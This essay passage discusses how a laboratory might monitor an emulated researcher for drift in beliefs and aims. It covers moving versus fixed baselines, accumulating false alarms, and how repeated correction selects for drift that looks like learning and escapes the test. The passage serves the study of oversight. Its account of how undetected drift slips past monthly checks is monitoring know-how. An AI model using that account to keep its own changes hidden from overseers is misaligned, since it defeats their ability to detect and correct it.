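Copies of different ages are more informative. The laboratory could start a new copy from the first-day snapshot every month, give it the evidence so far, and let it work alongside the older ones. If the older copies are always more sceptical than the younger ones despite having the same evidence, the length of their history is probably the cause. This would turn the replay into a continuous check, but nobody seems to have tried it with an emulated researcher.

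The remaining option is to consult Kolb. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a forum post about emulated people, argues that an emulation made once would tend to drift away from the original's state of mind. To keep a perfect understanding of the original person's goals, it would have to study that person continually. A research emulation should do this for goals but not for every opinion, because Kolb's present opinions also reflect her own separate work. Her time is best spent checking the beliefs behind expensive decisions and the emulation's goals, since other tests don't help much with goals.

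### How repeated checks can fail

A single check has known error rates, but a laboratory that checks every month faces further problems.

A gradual change can go unnoticed if the laboratory updates its baseline every month. Suppose it accepts any change of up to 0.05 from the previous month's answer. A belief that starts at 0.80 can then fall to 0.50 in six months and 0.20 in a year without setting off an alarm. A baseline fixed at 0.80 would set off an alarm in the second month, but it would also do so after every real change of mind, as a consistency score does.

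The laboratory can avoid both errors by moving the baseline only as far as a test has confirmed. In Kolb's case the new baseline is 0.50, although the emulation's own answer is 0.35. The confirming test should start from the first-day snapshot and use the whole log, because a replay from last month's state would carry over any drift already in that state.

False alarms also accumulate. If a test wrongly flags 10% of sound beliefs each month, and its errors are independent from month to month, it has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of flagging a given sound belief at least once in six months. A laboratory that resets a belief after every alarm would undo nearly half of what the emulation had rightly learned over that period.

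The most troublesome problem is selection. Suppose now that ten of the 20 drifted beliefs are obvious cases, and the test catches 80% of them. The other ten look just like learning, so the test flags only 10% of them, the same rate as for sound beliefs. Each month, the laboratory corrects the beliefs that the test flags. After three months, an average of less than 0.1 obvious cases and 7.3 hidden ones remain. The test now raises few alarms beyond the usual false ones, so the emulation seems almost free of drift, although more than a third of the original drift is still there. The same happens if the laboratory keeps restarting the emulation until a copy passes.

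The laboratory should therefore keep one set of questions for measurement only, and never use it to choose copies or write corrections. It should also ask Kolb about a random sample of beliefs that the test has not flagged. If she finds no drift in a sample of 20, as many as 14% of the unflagged beliefs could still have drifted, at 95% confidence.

### Which baselines should stay fixed

A reasonable rule is to fix the baselines for aims and standards of evidence on the first day, and to let those for factual beliefs and methods move by confirmed amounts. Letting every baseline move with confirmed changes would be simplest, but if standards of evidence loosen, later tests of factual beliefs loosen too, and aims are hard to test at all.

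The fixed baselines should be Kolb's own answers, not the emulation's. In the reminder experiment, the specific corrections were meant to match the student's behaviour at turn four. As the paper points out, stable behaviour is not necessarily accurate, and if the model had already been playing the student wrongly by then, the corrections would have preserved the mistake.

One objection to a fixed baseline is that people also legitimately revise their aims and standards. The Google DeepMind team that gave up its main method also changed how it judged methods, and a fixed baseline would have flagged that change even though the team could explain it well.

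The laboratory can fix a baseline and still allow change, provided it always measures the emulation's total change since the first day and only Kolb can approve a departure. If she approves one, the laboratory records it as a dated exception and leaves the original baseline in place, so that a long series of small exceptions remains visible. This still makes the emulation more conservative than she is, because she may be unavailable, or unable to judge an aim she does not yet appreciate. Over six months this probably does little harm, since people's general attitudes rarely change that fast. Over ten years it would do a lot, because Kolb's own aims and standards would probably have changed by then.
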